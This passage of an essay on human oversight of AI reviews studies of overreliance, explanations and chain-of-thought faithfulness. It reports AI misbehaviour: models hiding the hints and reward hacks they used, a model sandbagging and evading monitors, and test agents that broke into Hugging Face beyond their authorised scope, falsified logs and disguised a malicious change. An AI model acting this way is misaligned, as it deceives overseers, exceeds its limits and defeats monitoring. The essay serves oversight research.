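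The formula leaves out false alarms. If a check leads the operator to refuse 5% of correct proposals, and each needless refusal causes a loss of 20, the expected loss from false alarms at *p* = 0.01 is 0.99 × 0.05 × 20 = 0.99. This is more than half of the check's value of 1.6 before false alarms are counted.

### Overreliance in easy and hard mazes

People seem to make a rough version of this calculation. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) reports five experiments with 731 online workers, which tested whether people check more when checking is easier or errors matter more. In the main experiments, participants looked for which of four exits led out of a maze, with suggestions from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. The mazes measured 10 by 10, 25 by 25 or 50 by 50 squares.

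Some participants saw only the exit the AI suggested, and others also saw the path to it, either highlighted on the maze or written out as directions ("left, up, right"). Whenever the AI was wrong, its path went through a wall. The estimates below are in the units of the study's statistical model, not percentage points. An interval that includes zero means no clear effect.

| Change | Maze | Estimated reduction in overreliance (95% interval) |
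|---|---|---|
| Highlighted path instead of no explanation | Easy | 0.16 (−1.68 to 2.17) |
| The same | Medium | 0.92 (−0.31 to 2.08) |
| The same | Hard | 1.74 (0.89 to 2.76) |
| Highlighted path instead of written directions | Medium | 1.63 (0.56 to 2.78) |
| The same | Hard | 1.63 (0.69 to 2.57) |
| Bonus of 50 cents for each correct maze instead of 1 cent | Hard | 0.93 (0.41 to 1.46) |

In an easy maze, following the highlighted path saves little work because people can solve the maze almost as quickly themselves. In a hard maze it saves much more, and people accepted fewer wrong suggestions with it. Vasconcelos and colleagues had also expected a benefit in medium mazes but found no clear one. Written directions described the same path but were no better than no explanation, because participants had to trace them step by step. Highlighting also helped in hard mazes in the experiment with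 bonuses, which used new participants.

The fifth experiment measured how much people valued an explanation. They could earn 100 credits working with only the AI's suggestion, or fewer credits if they also saw its path through the maze. They gave up about 17 more credits to see the path in medium mazes than in easy ones, and about 19 more for a highlighted path than for written directions.

In a small exploratory test, 15 people used a display that marked in blue any part of a suggested path that lay beyond a wall, and none of them accepted a wrong suggestion. But a system that could detect that its path crossed a wall would not have proposed that path. In practice, such a display needs a separate program, such as software tests for a coding agent, to check each step of the proposal.

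These mazes are an ideal case for checkable explanations, because anyone can see that a line crosses a wall, and every wrong answer came with a visible mistake. The 2023 result shows that explanations can reduce overreliance under favourable conditions. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, compared types of AI assistance for fact-checking, which is closer to everyday work. People relied too much on an assistant that displayed its verdict, explanation and confidence. Showing only search results and evidence led to more appropriate trust. This fits the view that people benefit from material they can check, but the comparison also removed the verdict, and people may have over-relied on that.

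### Evidence for and against several options

Tim Miller, a computer scientist at the University of Queensland, argues in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) that an AI system should help people test their own hypotheses instead of giving them a verdict. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) calls the usual approach, in which the system picks an answer and justifies it, "recommend and defend". Under Miller's approach, a doctor would see that diseases A and C are the most likely, rather than being told that the patient has A, and could then look up the evidence for and against each. Miller calls this evaluative AI, and concedes that recommendations may work better for decisions made at scale.

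Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, tested the idea with 302 people, who each judged whether 12 houses would sell for a low, medium or high price. The system calculated how strongly each feature of a house, such as its age, supported each price band:

weight of evidence = log(share of houses in this band with the feature ÷ share of other houses with it).

This is the logarithm of a likelihood ratio, so a positive weight supports the band and a negative weight counts against it. One group saw the system's prediction and the evidence about it. A second group saw the same evidence but wasn't told the prediction or which price band the evidence was about. A third group saw the evidence about all three bands but no prediction. The researchers chose the 12 houses so that the system was wrong about six of them.

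| | Prediction and its evidence | Evidence for the hidden prediction | Evidence for every option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error-catching rate | 26% | 46% | 47% |
| False-rejection rate | 18% | 41% | 24% |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| Average time | 17.9 minutes | 18.6 minutes | 18.1 minutes |

(For the groups that saw no prediction, catching an error means choosing a different band from the system's wrong one. The Brier score is the average squared gap between a person's stated probability and the outcome.)

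Compared with a recommendation, evidence for every option helped people catch about 21 percentage points more of the errors, but it also led them to reject about 7 points more of the correct predictions. That is worthwhile when half the predictions are wrong. If the same rates held for a system that is right 90% of the time, it would be worthwhile only if a missed error did at least about 3 times as much harm as a needless rejection. For a system that is right 99% of the time, a missed error would have to do about 32 times as much harm.

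The evidence could also mislead people. For one expensive house, all the evidence about the medium band supported it, and there was strong evidence against the high band. Every participant who saw this evidence and explained their choice in a follow-up experiment picked medium. They had weighed the evidence as the designers intended, but the evidence was wrong. Showing several options doesn't help if one faulty model supplies the evidence for all of them.

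A second test found no benefit. Kornowicz (2024), in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, asked 375 people in Germany to estimate the chance that each of four individuals earned more than the median income, given 20 characteristics such as age and education.

| Help from the AI | Brier score | Average time per estimate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.200 | 41 seconds |
| Recommendation only | 0.173 | 41 seconds |
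| Evidence for and against | 0.185 | 56 seconds |
| Recommendation and evidence | 0.201 | 57 seconds |
| Evidence for and against, on request | 0.230 | 52 seconds |

The version closest to Miller's proposal, which gave evidence on request, had the worst average score, but the differences in accuracy could be due to chance. Groups with and without evidence did differ reliably in time. Only 57 of the 91 people who had to ask for evidence looked at all of it in every round. People with any form of AI help mentioned fewer of the individuals' characteristics when they described how they had decided, which may mean they left some of the thinking to the system.

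The two experiments measured different things. Le and colleagues included many wrong predictions, so their participants had more errors to catch. None of those participants worked without AI help. Kornowicz gave each person only four estimates and used a model that barely outperformed unaided people, so there was little for evidence to improve.

Miller's latest experiment also found no gain in accuracy. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026), 290 people judged whether a given theme was present in a set of 16 words, with help from an AI that was right 70% of the time. People who explored evidence without a recommendation were about as accurate as people who saw only a recommendation, but took 48.5 seconds per puzzle instead of 28.9.

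Benk and Miller emphasise that people given a recommendation needed less evidence before saying that a theme was present. All three versions with a recommendation lowered this threshold by 0.19 to 0.34 on their scale, compared with no AI help. The version with evidence alone lowered it by 0.09, which could be chance. A lower threshold means more false alarms and fewer misses, so they warn that a forensic analyst with a recommendation could accuse more innocent people while staying just as accurate. But unaided participants leaned strongly towards answering no, so the recommendations may have corrected part of an existing bias. The gap between evidence alone and a bare recommendation is also small, and the reported comparisons are with unaided people.

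The tests suggest that evidence for several options can help people catch errors when the system is often wrong, but that it also takes more time or leads to more false rejections. That makes the approach better suited to rare, serious diagnoses than to routine file edits. *Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI* (Yin, Miller and colleagues, 2026) proposes that several models with different sources and styles of reasoning debate the options. This could reduce the reliance on a single faulty model, but the position paper sets out a research agenda and does not test the idea.

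### Criticism from another AI system

A second AI system can also look for faults in a proposal. A specific criticism, such as "this program fails for customers who joined on 29 February", shows the operator what to test, which makes the check easier and more likely to find the error. *FindTheFlaws* (2025), which presents a collection of solutions with known errors for research on oversight, cites an earlier experiment in which people found about 50% more flaws in summaries when they also read a model's criticisms.

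People can also judge criticisms of an answer instead of the answer itself. *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025) reports an experiment in which people first answered exam questions, then criticised an AI's answers, and then judged criticisms of those answers. On Chinese university-entrance mathematics, a small model got 46% right. People reached 53% when they criticised its answers and 56% when they judged the criticisms. On an English test with a larger model, people took 22.4 minutes to answer and 15.5 minutes to judge criticisms. This supports the idea that judging can be easier than solving, but people who judged criticisms still got 44% of the mathematics wrong.

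In their own experiment, Recchia and colleagues gave 192 people four difficult questions each, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Everyone could question a chatbot that answered three of the four correctly when asked directly. Half the participants first read AI-written arguments for both possible answers, so they always saw a case against the chatbot's answer.

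| | Share of correct answers |
|---|---|
| Chatbot alone | 75% |
| People who read arguments for both answers | 73% |
| People who read no arguments | 69% |

The arguments did not significantly improve accuracy overall. They did help people when the chatbot's direct answer was wrong, although this finding comes from an unplanned analysis. The two groups together overcame 72 of the 192 wrong answers (37.5%). In 20 of those cases, the chatbot gave the right answer when the participant asked. In 40 others, about a fifth of all the wrong answers, participants caught the error through their own probing, by drawing out contradictions or combining several pieces of information. These were models from 2023, and a newer chatbot might make fewer mistakes but also contradict itself less, which would give people fewer clues.

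A shared critique can also bring reviewers' ratings closer together without making them more accurate. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) reports a feasibility study in which four people rated a submission to an AI research conference after reading the same AI-written critique. They gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6, while the conference's reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. Three of the four thought the critique improved the quality of their work. One participant who also consulted the manuscript worried that the critique could be biased or insufficiently validated. The study is too small to show how common the effect is, but an organisation that wants independent opinions from several operators loses some of that independence if they all start from the same critique.

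### Uncertainty estimates and known failure conditions

An average value of *p* in the checking formula is a poor guide to individual proposals. Suppose that 5 of 100 proposals are wrong and a check costs 10, with *q* = 0.8 and *L* = 200 as before. A check is worth 8 on average, so the operator shouldn't check any of them. Now suppose the system marks 20 proposals as risky, including 4 of the 5 that are wrong. The chance of error among these is 20%, so each check is worth 32. Checking all 20 costs 200 and avoids an expected loss of 640.

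An estimate is well calibrated if proposals given a 5% chance of being wrong are wrong 5% of the time. A badly calibrated estimate leads the operator to check the wrong things. Suppose a check costs 5 again and the estimated error rate is 1% when the true rate is 5%. The operator skips every check because each one seems to be worth 1.6, when it is actually worth 8. This raises the total cost per 100 proposals from 700 to 1,000. If the estimate is 5% when the true rate is 1%, the operator makes unnecessary checks, and the total rises from 200 to 540.

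However, an estimate can be well calibrated and still not help the operator choose which proposals to check. If a system is wrong 5% of the time and attaches "5% chance of error" to every proposal, it is perfectly calibrated, but the estimate is the same for right and wrong proposals (a likelihood ratio of 1). Confident mistakes are the most dangerous, because the estimate directs the operator's attention away from them. Le and colleagues found enough confident mistakes to include three among their 12 houses.

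An estimate may also be more useful for deciding which cases reach a person than as something for that person to read. Jain and colleagues got better results by using the AI's confidence to combine its ratings with people's than by relying on either alone. But when they displayed the confidence together with the AI's verdict and explanation, people relied on the AI too much. (They displayed all three together, so the confidence may not have been to blame.)

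Lists of known failure conditions let operators adjust *p* themselves. Fok and Weld give the example of a camera's automatic exposure, which is usually accurate but can go wrong in snowy landscapes. Experienced photographers know to override the setting there, even if the camera gives no warning. Failures can also depend on which answer the system gives. If it rarely gives a false positive, the operator can accept its positive answers and save their effort for checking the negative ones. Unlike a confidence score, such a list doesn't depend on the system detecting when it is likely to be wrong. But operators may overlook whatever the list leaves out, as people did with incomplete diagrams of causes.

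### Proposals that nobody can check in time

The most serious objection to this view is that many proposals are too hard to check, or need an answer too soon. Fok and Weld themselves accept that most tasks don't allow easy verification. Nobody can check a prediction that a borrower will repay a loan, because one of two borrowers with identical applications can repay while the other defaults. Expertise doesn't remove the problem. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), people judged tutoring decisions with an AI's help. When the AI's suggestion was wrong and came without an explanation, experienced tutors were wrong 66% of the time and members of the public 76%.

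Under time pressure, a recommendation can be more useful than evidence. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) tested AI support for medical experts who had to decide quickly about lifesaving treatment. Compared with no AI support, a summary of the patient's information plus a recommendation improved their decisions, but the summary alone had no significant effect on their accuracy. A recommendation that conflicts with an expert's first impression may prompt them to reconsider, whereas people in a hurry tend to search a summary for evidence that supports what they already think. The result goes against Miller's proposal in the kind of high-stakes case it is meant for, although the study tested only one type of summary.

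Checking is still useful when time is short, but the operator has to choose what to check. In ten minutes, three three-minute checks worth 4 points each are better than one ten-minute check worth 8. Partial checks can also help. Fok and Weld suggest that a path covering 90% of a maze might save enough work to be useful, and an operator who can't review a whole program can still test how it handles unusual dates.

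None of this helps when *q* is close to zero, as it is for an operator who approves a chemical procedure without knowing any chemistry. The check is then worth almost nothing, however large the potential loss, and a clearer explanation won't change that unless it gives the operator something they can test. The operator can still reduce *L* by asking for a smaller or reversible first step, find someone who can check the proposal, or refuse it.

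## The view that operators need evidence beyond the system's own account

An operator can test a billing program or trace a path through a maze without relying on the system's own account, but goals are harder to check. If an agent displays "Goal: tidy the project folder", the operator cannot test that statement, which came from the same model as the proposal. Some researchers therefore argue that operators need evidence the system did not write for them, such as its working notes, a record of its actions or a measurement of its internal activity.

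One reason for this view is that a language model generates a statement of its goal the same way it generates any other text, and nothing in that process forces the statement to match whatever led to the proposal. The statement can be false without any intent to deceive, since a mistake such as the stray `~/` would distort the agent's account as well as its command. Training that rewards convincing output can make what a model states differ more from what it does.

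Asking the system for more detail doesn't solve this, because the detail comes from the same source. A ten-page statement is no more informative than "tidy the project folder" if agents with the wrong goal would write the same thing.

### The copied essay and the tampered camera

In 2016 the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano described a general version of this difficulty, the informed oversight problem, in which an overseer has to judge the actions of an agent that has relevant information the overseer lacks. *Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight* restates his example of an agent asked to write an original critical analysis that draws on the books in a library without plagiarising them. The agent can copy a passage after opening one book, but the overseer doesn't know which book it opened and might have to compare the analysis with the whole library to detect copying.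 Even an overseer who writes better than the agent can therefore approve a plagiarised analysis.

The problem gets worse if the overseer's approval also trains the agent. Copied and original essays earn the same approval, and copying takes less work, so training favours copying.

A list of the books the agent opened would narrow the overseer's search to a few books. The list should come from the library's records, since an agent that names its sources can leave one out. Even those records can miss a source, because the agent may have memorised a book during training and never need to open it.

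Christiano raised the possibility of rewarding the agent for informative explanations as well as for good work. Saunders, in *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations*, points out that this fails when an honest explanation lowers the overseer's opinion of the work. Suppose the overseer gives 9 points to an essay that looks original, 2 to one they know is copied, and up to 3 more for an informative explanation. An agent that copies and keeps quiet gets 9 points, while one that copies and explains gets 5. A bonus of more than 7 would make honesty score higher, but to set a large enough bonus, the designer would have to know how many points the agent would lose by being honest.

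*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report for the non-profit Alignment Research Center, considers a model that predicts what cameras will show and a planner that picks actions leading to good pictures. The center's later note, *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, illustrates this with a diamond in a vault. In one future the diamond stays where it is, and in another somebody tampers with the cameras so that it only appears to be there. The operator sees the same picture in both cases. But the model had to take the tampering into account to predict that picture, so the fact the operator needs is somewhere in its calculations.

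The obvious remedy is to train the model to answer the question "Is the diamond still there?"

| What happens | What the camera shows | True answer | Answer a person would give from the picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays | Diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it openly | Empty vault | No | No |
| A thief takes it and tampers with the camera | Diamond | No | Yes |

People can mark the model's answers only in cases they can judge, which are the first two rows. In those rows, a model that gives the true answer and a model that gives whatever answer a person would believe both get full marks. The two models differ only in the third row, where the operator most needs the truth and cannot mark the answer.

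This thought experiment shows that a record of correct answers in checkable cases is weak support for the answers in uncheckable ones, though it can't show how often real systems behave this way. EleutherAI's *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* accepts that asking a model what it thinks can sometimes be reasonable, but notes that nobody has a surefire way to find out what a trained model believes.

Programmers face a milder version of this problem when an agent makes a failing test pass by rewriting the test instead of fixing the program. The test result looks the same either way, but the developer can inspect what the agent changed in the test, whereas the vault's operator has only the picture.

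### Planting a hint to test the written reasoning

Many current models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This text seems like better evidence than an explanation written afterwards, because the model uses it to reach the answer. But it is good evidence only if it is faithful, meaning it accurately describes what led the model to its answer.

Nobody can read the true cause off a model directly, so researchers create one and see whether the text reports it.

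1. Ask a multiple-choice question and record the answer, say B.
2. Ask again with a hint added, such as a remark that a professor favours C.
3. If the answer changes to C, the hint probably caused the change.
4. Check whether the written reasoning mentions the hint.

If a hint changes 120 answers and the reasoning mentions it in 30 of those cases, the model scores 25%. (Some answers change by chance when a model sees a question twice, so careful studies estimate that number and correct for it.)

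Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran this test in *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025). When the models used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. In a second experiment, the researchers trained models in settings where a flaw in the scoring gave points for wrong answers. The models learned to exploit the flaw in more than 99% of cases, but in five of the six settings they mentioned it less than 2% of the time.

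These rates determine how much an operator can conclude from reasoning that looks clean. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a hidden shortcut produced an answer, and that the model never mentions a shortcut it didn't use. If the model mentions a share *m* of the shortcuts it does use, then after reading text with no mention of one,

chance of a shortcut = 0.2 × (1 − *m*) ÷ (0.2 × (1 − *m*) + 0.8).

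| Share of shortcuts that the text mentions | Chance of a shortcut when the text mentions none |
|---|---|
| 2% | 19.7% |
| 25% | 15.8% |
| 39% | 13.2% |
| 90% | 2.4% |

Operators can take a mention of a shortcut in a model's reasoning seriously, because it is strong evidence that the model used one, however often models disclose them. But at the rates Chen and colleagues measured, reasoning that mentions no shortcut gives little assurance that the model didn't use one.

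Later results vary widely. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) cites a test by Young of 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Their faithfulness scores ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, and a model's training method predicted its score better than its size did. The paper also cites evidence that a common form of training, which rewards only correct final answers, lowers faithfulness by 10 to 14 points while accuracy stays the same.

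Whether a model reports a hint also depends on the type of hint. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 solved 445 logic puzzles. The model acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time but reported fewer than 2% of helpful ones. Unreported help also matters to an operator because a system that gets the right answer from a hint may fail without one.

Part of the variation comes from the method of measurement. A judge, usually another AI model, has to decide whether a passage counts as mentioning the hint, and *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) reports that the score is sensitive to this decision. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examines how a model's final answer can diverge from its reasoning. An operator who sees only the final answer could miss a hint that the reasoning mentions.

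Planted hints also test only a simple kind of influence. A model can copy a suggested answer without writing out any reasoning, but it may be unable to plan a long task without doing so. Sydney Von Arx and Amy Deng of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, made this argument in *CoT may be highly informative despite unfaithfulness* (2025). When they used hints that took work to exploit, the written reasoning nearly always showed that the model had used them. This is encouraging for operators overseeing an agent on a complicated task, provided that the agent needs to write in order to think.

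Another type of test checks whether a model's answer depends on its written steps. *Lie to Me* describes how Lanham and colleagues cut Claude models' reasoning short, inserted mistakes or reworded it to see whether the answer changed. If a model gives the same answer after a step is corrupted, that step probably did not produce the answer. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* mentions a similar measurement in which steps beyond the first 70–85% of the text had no further influence on the answer. An operator who reads only the last paragraph of the reasoning may therefore be reading the part that affected the answer least.

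### Written reasoning that monitors can use less

Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, list the conditions that must hold before anyone can catch harmful behaviour by reading a model's reasoning. The model must need written reasoning for complex work. The text must be readable and match the computation behind it. The monitor, whether a person or a system, must recognise the harm in the text and catch more of it than it would from the model's actions alone.

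OpenAI's flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, does worse on several of these conditions than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra is better at controlling its own chain of thought and less likely to include incriminating information in it. Forkast reports that the score on OpenAI's measure of control rose from 16.1% to 60.9%. It calls this an improvement, but it is a loss for operators because a model that can shape its reasoning on request can also shape it to suit a reader.

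*Astra is hard to monitor* explains that OpenAI tested Astra with and without pressure to evade its monitors. Under pressure, Astra could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes got past the monitors on sabotage tasks. OpenAI found no sign that the model hides messages in innocent-looking text, and infers that the risk may be largely confined to tasks that need little reasoning. Astra's monitorability scores also fell in the tests without pressure. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the system card, which describes the scores as "significantly lower" than Sol's for most output lengths.

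OpenAI also reports that Astra is better aligned than Sol. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour. That figure is hard to interpret because monitorability also dropped. Suppose Sol misbehaved 100 times and the monitor caught 80 cases. Forty flags for Astra could mean 50 cases with 80% detected, or 100 cases with 40% detected. If the monitor relied partly on the reasoning text, operators can't tell from the flags alone which is true. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also bases its claim of better alignment on other evaluations. In a revision six days after publication, OpenAI warns readers to weigh the absence of observed failures against the limits of monitoring.

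The same revision stresses that OpenAI counts one worrying behaviour, reasoning about how graders or monitors will judge the work, only when the model writes it down. The count could therefore fall because the model writes down less of this reasoning, even if it still reasons about its graders as much as before.

Other developers report similar trends. Davies and Bearman quote Google DeepMind's description of its Gemini 4 Argon model as "more challenging" to monitor than earlier ones, though still legible, and say that Anthropic has raised similar concerns about its most powerful models. One possible cause is the looped transformer that press reports say Astra uses, which passes information through the same layers several times before producing the next piece of text and so can do more of its reasoning without writing it down. Davies and Bearman note that OpenAI has not categorically confirmed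 that Astra uses this architecture. The experts Fortune (2026) interviewed worried less about Astra itself than about the precedent it sets for other companies, which might go further and build models whose reasoning nobody can read.

Developers can also damage this evidence by using it to correct the model. Davies and Bearman warn that if developers penalise a model for writing down bad intentions, it may learn to hide them and still act on them.

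### What text, logs and internal measurements each leave out

Written reasoning is one of several records an operator might consult, and each has different gaps.

| Record | What it can show about goals and means | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | Aims, doubts and rejected options that the model puts into words | Influences the model doesn't mention, and any reasoning it does without text |
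| Action log | Commands, files, accounts and outside services that the system used | The purpose of an action, activity outside the logged tools, and false entries |
| Internal measurement | Information that the model represents but doesn't write down | What the model uses the information for, and anything nobody thought to look for |

An action log is strongest as evidence of what an agent did. It can establish that an agent opened a customer database, whatever the agent says about its intentions. But the log entry would be the same whether the agent opened the database to fix a billing error, to copy the addresses, or because it mistook the database for a test version. The agent's written reasoning can distinguish between these explanations if it accurately reflects why the agent acted.

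Measurements of a model's internal activity provide evidence that doesn't depend on the text it writes. A language model computes with long lists of numbers, called activations, which change with every word it reads or writes. Researchers can train a small program, called a probe, to recognise patterns in these numbers, such as the one that appears when the model has settled on an answer. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* cites work by Esakkiraja and colleagues showing that models decide on some answers before they write any reasoning. In those cases, the text that follows looks like deliberation but justifies a choice the model has already made.

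Researchers train a probe on examples whose correct label they know, so in the vault example, a probe for "the diamond is there" may instead detect "a person would think the diamond is there". A probe also detects only what researchers built it to detect. The pattern it finds can be present without affecting the output. To show that the model uses the pattern, researchers have to alter the activations and see whether the behaviour changes, much as they do with planted hints.

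The Alignment Research Center proposes a method that does not need the labels. Researchers would work out what usually makes the model predict a picture of the diamond, then set an alarm to go off when something else produces the same prediction. The operator would learn from the alarm that a normal picture had an unusual cause, but not what the cause was. The Center's note presents this as an informal research plan.

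Some practical evidence suggests that people are better able to uncover a model's goals when they can do more than converse with it. For *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model with a hidden aim, which was to exploit known flaws in the systems that score AI answers, and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams that could examine the model's internals and training data found the aim, while the fourth, which could only converse with the model, did not. The comparison doesn't separate the value of the internals from that of the training data, and an operator at work rarely has either. OpenAI also concludes from its Astra results that the field needs auditing methods that go beyond the chain of thought. But nobody has yet shown that ordinary operators make better decisions when they can see a reading of a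 model's activations.

### The agents that broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI for their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They had unusually good records: about 1,300 transcripts, each with an agent's actions and raw chain of thought, and more than 70,000 messages and files from an unauthorised message board where about 1,200 agents had exchanged information.

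Each agent had an assignment from ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. The agent had to attack one practice program through one specified weakness and retrieve a hidden string, the flag, as proof. The assignment didn't involve Hugging Face or other agents. An observer with the assignment and a log of the break-in might reasonably have concluded that the agents were looking for the answers.

The agents' messages and reasoning suggested that their main aim was instead to learn how the test was scored and make a false success look genuine. The creators estimated that 30–40% of the tasks were impossible, and agents given one looked for ways to cheat. They soon had a way to produce the flags without solving the tasks. But they had read the paper describing the test and expected an automated scorer to read their transcripts and disqualify them. They hoped to find clues about how the scorer worked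 at Hugging Face.

An analysis of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour found these reasons in their transcripts (an agent could have several).

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
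| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Understanding the scorer was the main motive for about 60 of the 100, and finding solutions or other agents' records was the main motive for about 30. An AI model assigned these labels and the investigators did not have time to check them carefully, so the large differences are more trustworthy than the exact counts.

As far as the investigators understood, OpenAI's version of the test had no scorer of the kind that worried the agents, and the agents could have succeeded by handing in the flags they already had. Their aim therefore rested on a false belief, and somebody who knew how OpenAI ran the test would have had little reason to guess that aim from their actions. Knowing the aim gives an operator reason to remove the impossible tasks and correct what agents believe about the scoring, whereas "the agents wanted the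 answers" would suggest only locking the answers away more securely.

The reasoning also showed that some agents put the group's goal above their own assignments. Several agreed to experiments that would probably ruin their chances, to gather information for the rest. One with a large budget left reasoned that its prospects were poor anyway and concluded, "Sacrifice rational." A score for each task would have recorded these runs as ordinary failures.

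Agents also wrote that the attack went beyond what they were authorized to do. "The user only authorizes target server," one noted. Another acknowledged the same limit, then wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." These lines show that the agents understood the scope of the task. A search of all the transcripts found that only three to six agents considered alerting a person, and none alerted anyone.

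The agents sometimes gave false accounts of their own work. One submitted a malicious change to a private repository under the label "isolated diagnostics", and anyone who approved changes based on their descriptions would have approved it. The action logs were not fully reliable either. About 7% of the transcripts contained entries that agents had deliberately falsified. For example, one log shows the output "SPOOFTEST" for a command that should have printed "REAL". All the cases Wijk and colleagues found were small, obvious experiments, but they could not rule out subtler ones.

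The agents took trouble to disguise their actions but showed little interest in disguising their reasoning, even though a scorer with the full transcript could have read both. The investigators don't know why. They suggest that the agents may have been unconcerned about who reads their chains of thought because OpenAI avoids training on them. If so, the written reasoning was the more candid record because nobody had optimised it.

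The case is strong evidence that written reasoning can reveal a goal that is not clear from the assignment or the actions, but weaker evidence that the stated motives were complete. The investigators could not run the research model behind about 95% of the agents, so they could not, for instance, test whether new agents would still attack if told that no scorer would read their transcripts. Transcripts also cannot explain where such a motive came from. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigations of this kind to cover whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour as well. Later models may also write less candidly, as Astra's results suggest.

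The record also did not stop the attack. Davies and Bearman report that, according to OpenAI, its system for monitoring chains of thought would probably have caught the activity, but the system was not running at the time.

### Whether an operator could use any of this

Critics of this view can point to the same investigation. Transcripts often contained many millions of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. One million tokens is roughly 750,000 words, which takes 50 hours to read at 250 words a minute. Even at one million tokens each, 1,300 transcripts would take one person more than 30 working years to read. Even a few messages were hard to follow, because agents wrote in a dense shorthand that made little sense without its context. A developer with a deadline can't use material like this, and a list of activations would be even less useful.

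Wijk and colleagues used AI agents for most of the reading, which cost about $400,000 in computing credits, or some $300 per transcript. The AI analysts wrote well over a thousand pages, which were hard to check. One overlooked a large amount of data, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about. The analyst that described the "isolated diagnostics" change did not spell out that the change was malicious and deceptive. All the analysts ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also powered about 5% of the agents under investigation, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them.

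The objection is right about raw records, but an operator can benefit from a record without reading it. An automated monitor can search the record and show the operator a single passage, such as the line "The user only authorizes target server" next to the log entry for a connection to a different one. The operator can compare the two in a minute without knowing how models work. OpenAI now uses a version of this internally for Astra, where a monitor reviews all work that involves tools and alerts people who can stop it.

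Such a monitor reduces how much the operator has to read, but it still produces many false alarms when misbehaviour is rare. Suppose 10 of 10,000 sessions are harmful, and the monitor catches 8 of them and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. The operator gets about 108 alarms, of which 8 are real. That is far better than searching 10,000 sessions, but only if each alarm comes with evidence that the operator can check quickly, because otherwise the operator has to trust another AI system's account.

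Most operators also have no access to the model's raw reasoning. Davies and Bearman acknowledge that developers have reasons to withhold it, since competitors could use it to train their own models. Even the investigators could publish only 30 raw excerpts and had to paraphrase others. Davies and Bearman therefore want developers to give qualified outsiders access and to regularly publish measurements of how far people can rely on the reasoning. No leading developer yet publishes all five measurements they recommend, though each has been published by at least one. An operator could use these figures, like the table of shortcuts above, to decide how much reassurance to take from a clean record.

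### Accounts that the operator can check

Another objection is that this view discards a useful and easily obtained source of evidence, the system's own account. People rely on statements from colleagues, contractors and witnesses whose minds they can't inspect, and check what they can. An agent's report that a command will delete three folders is valuable even if nobody knows how the agent produced it, because an operator can check it against a file listing in seconds. The path drawn through Fok and Weld's maze was useful for the same reason.

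The objection succeeds for expected results, and for means as long as the action log is reliable. An agent that says it will change only the files in one folder has made a claim the operator can check. If the log then shows a change elsewhere, the mismatch is a warning, whatever the cause. The statement is most useful when the agent makes it before acting, because the agent can't then adjust it to fit what happened.

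Operators can check a system's stated goal only indirectly, by seeing whether its actions fit that goal. An agent whose goal was to attack one practice program had no reason to look for credentials at another company. An operator who compared the assignment with a list of the outside services each agent contacted could have seen that something was wrong without reading any reasoning, but still wouldn't have known what goal the agents were pursuing.

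The indirect check, which compares an agent's account with its actions, fails when the true goal and the stated goal call for the same visible actions. A copied essay and an original one can both be on time, on topic and well written. An agent whose goal is to satisfy a grader and an agent whose goal is to produce a working program will both write code that passes the tests, and their behavior will differ only when they reach a case that the tests don't cover. An operator who has to approve the work before then can't tell from the comparison which goal the agent has.

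## The view that information gives no control without authority, time and skill

Information gives control only if it reaches somebody who can act on it in time and has the skill and will to do so. The agents that broke into Hugging Face wrote that they were exceeding their authorised scope, but nobody acted on this because the monitor for such text was not running. Some researchers in law, psychology and computer science conclude that no display can make up for an operator's lack of authority, time or skill.

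### Removing four conditions one at a time

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) argues that a person oversees a system effectively if and only if they meet four conditions.

- **Causal power:** they can change the system or its effects.
- **Epistemic access:** they know enough about the situation, including which action would reduce the risk.
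- **Self-control:** they can decide on an action and carry it out, which takes attention and a clear head.
- **Fitting intentions:** they want to reduce the risk, while giving other people's interests due weight.

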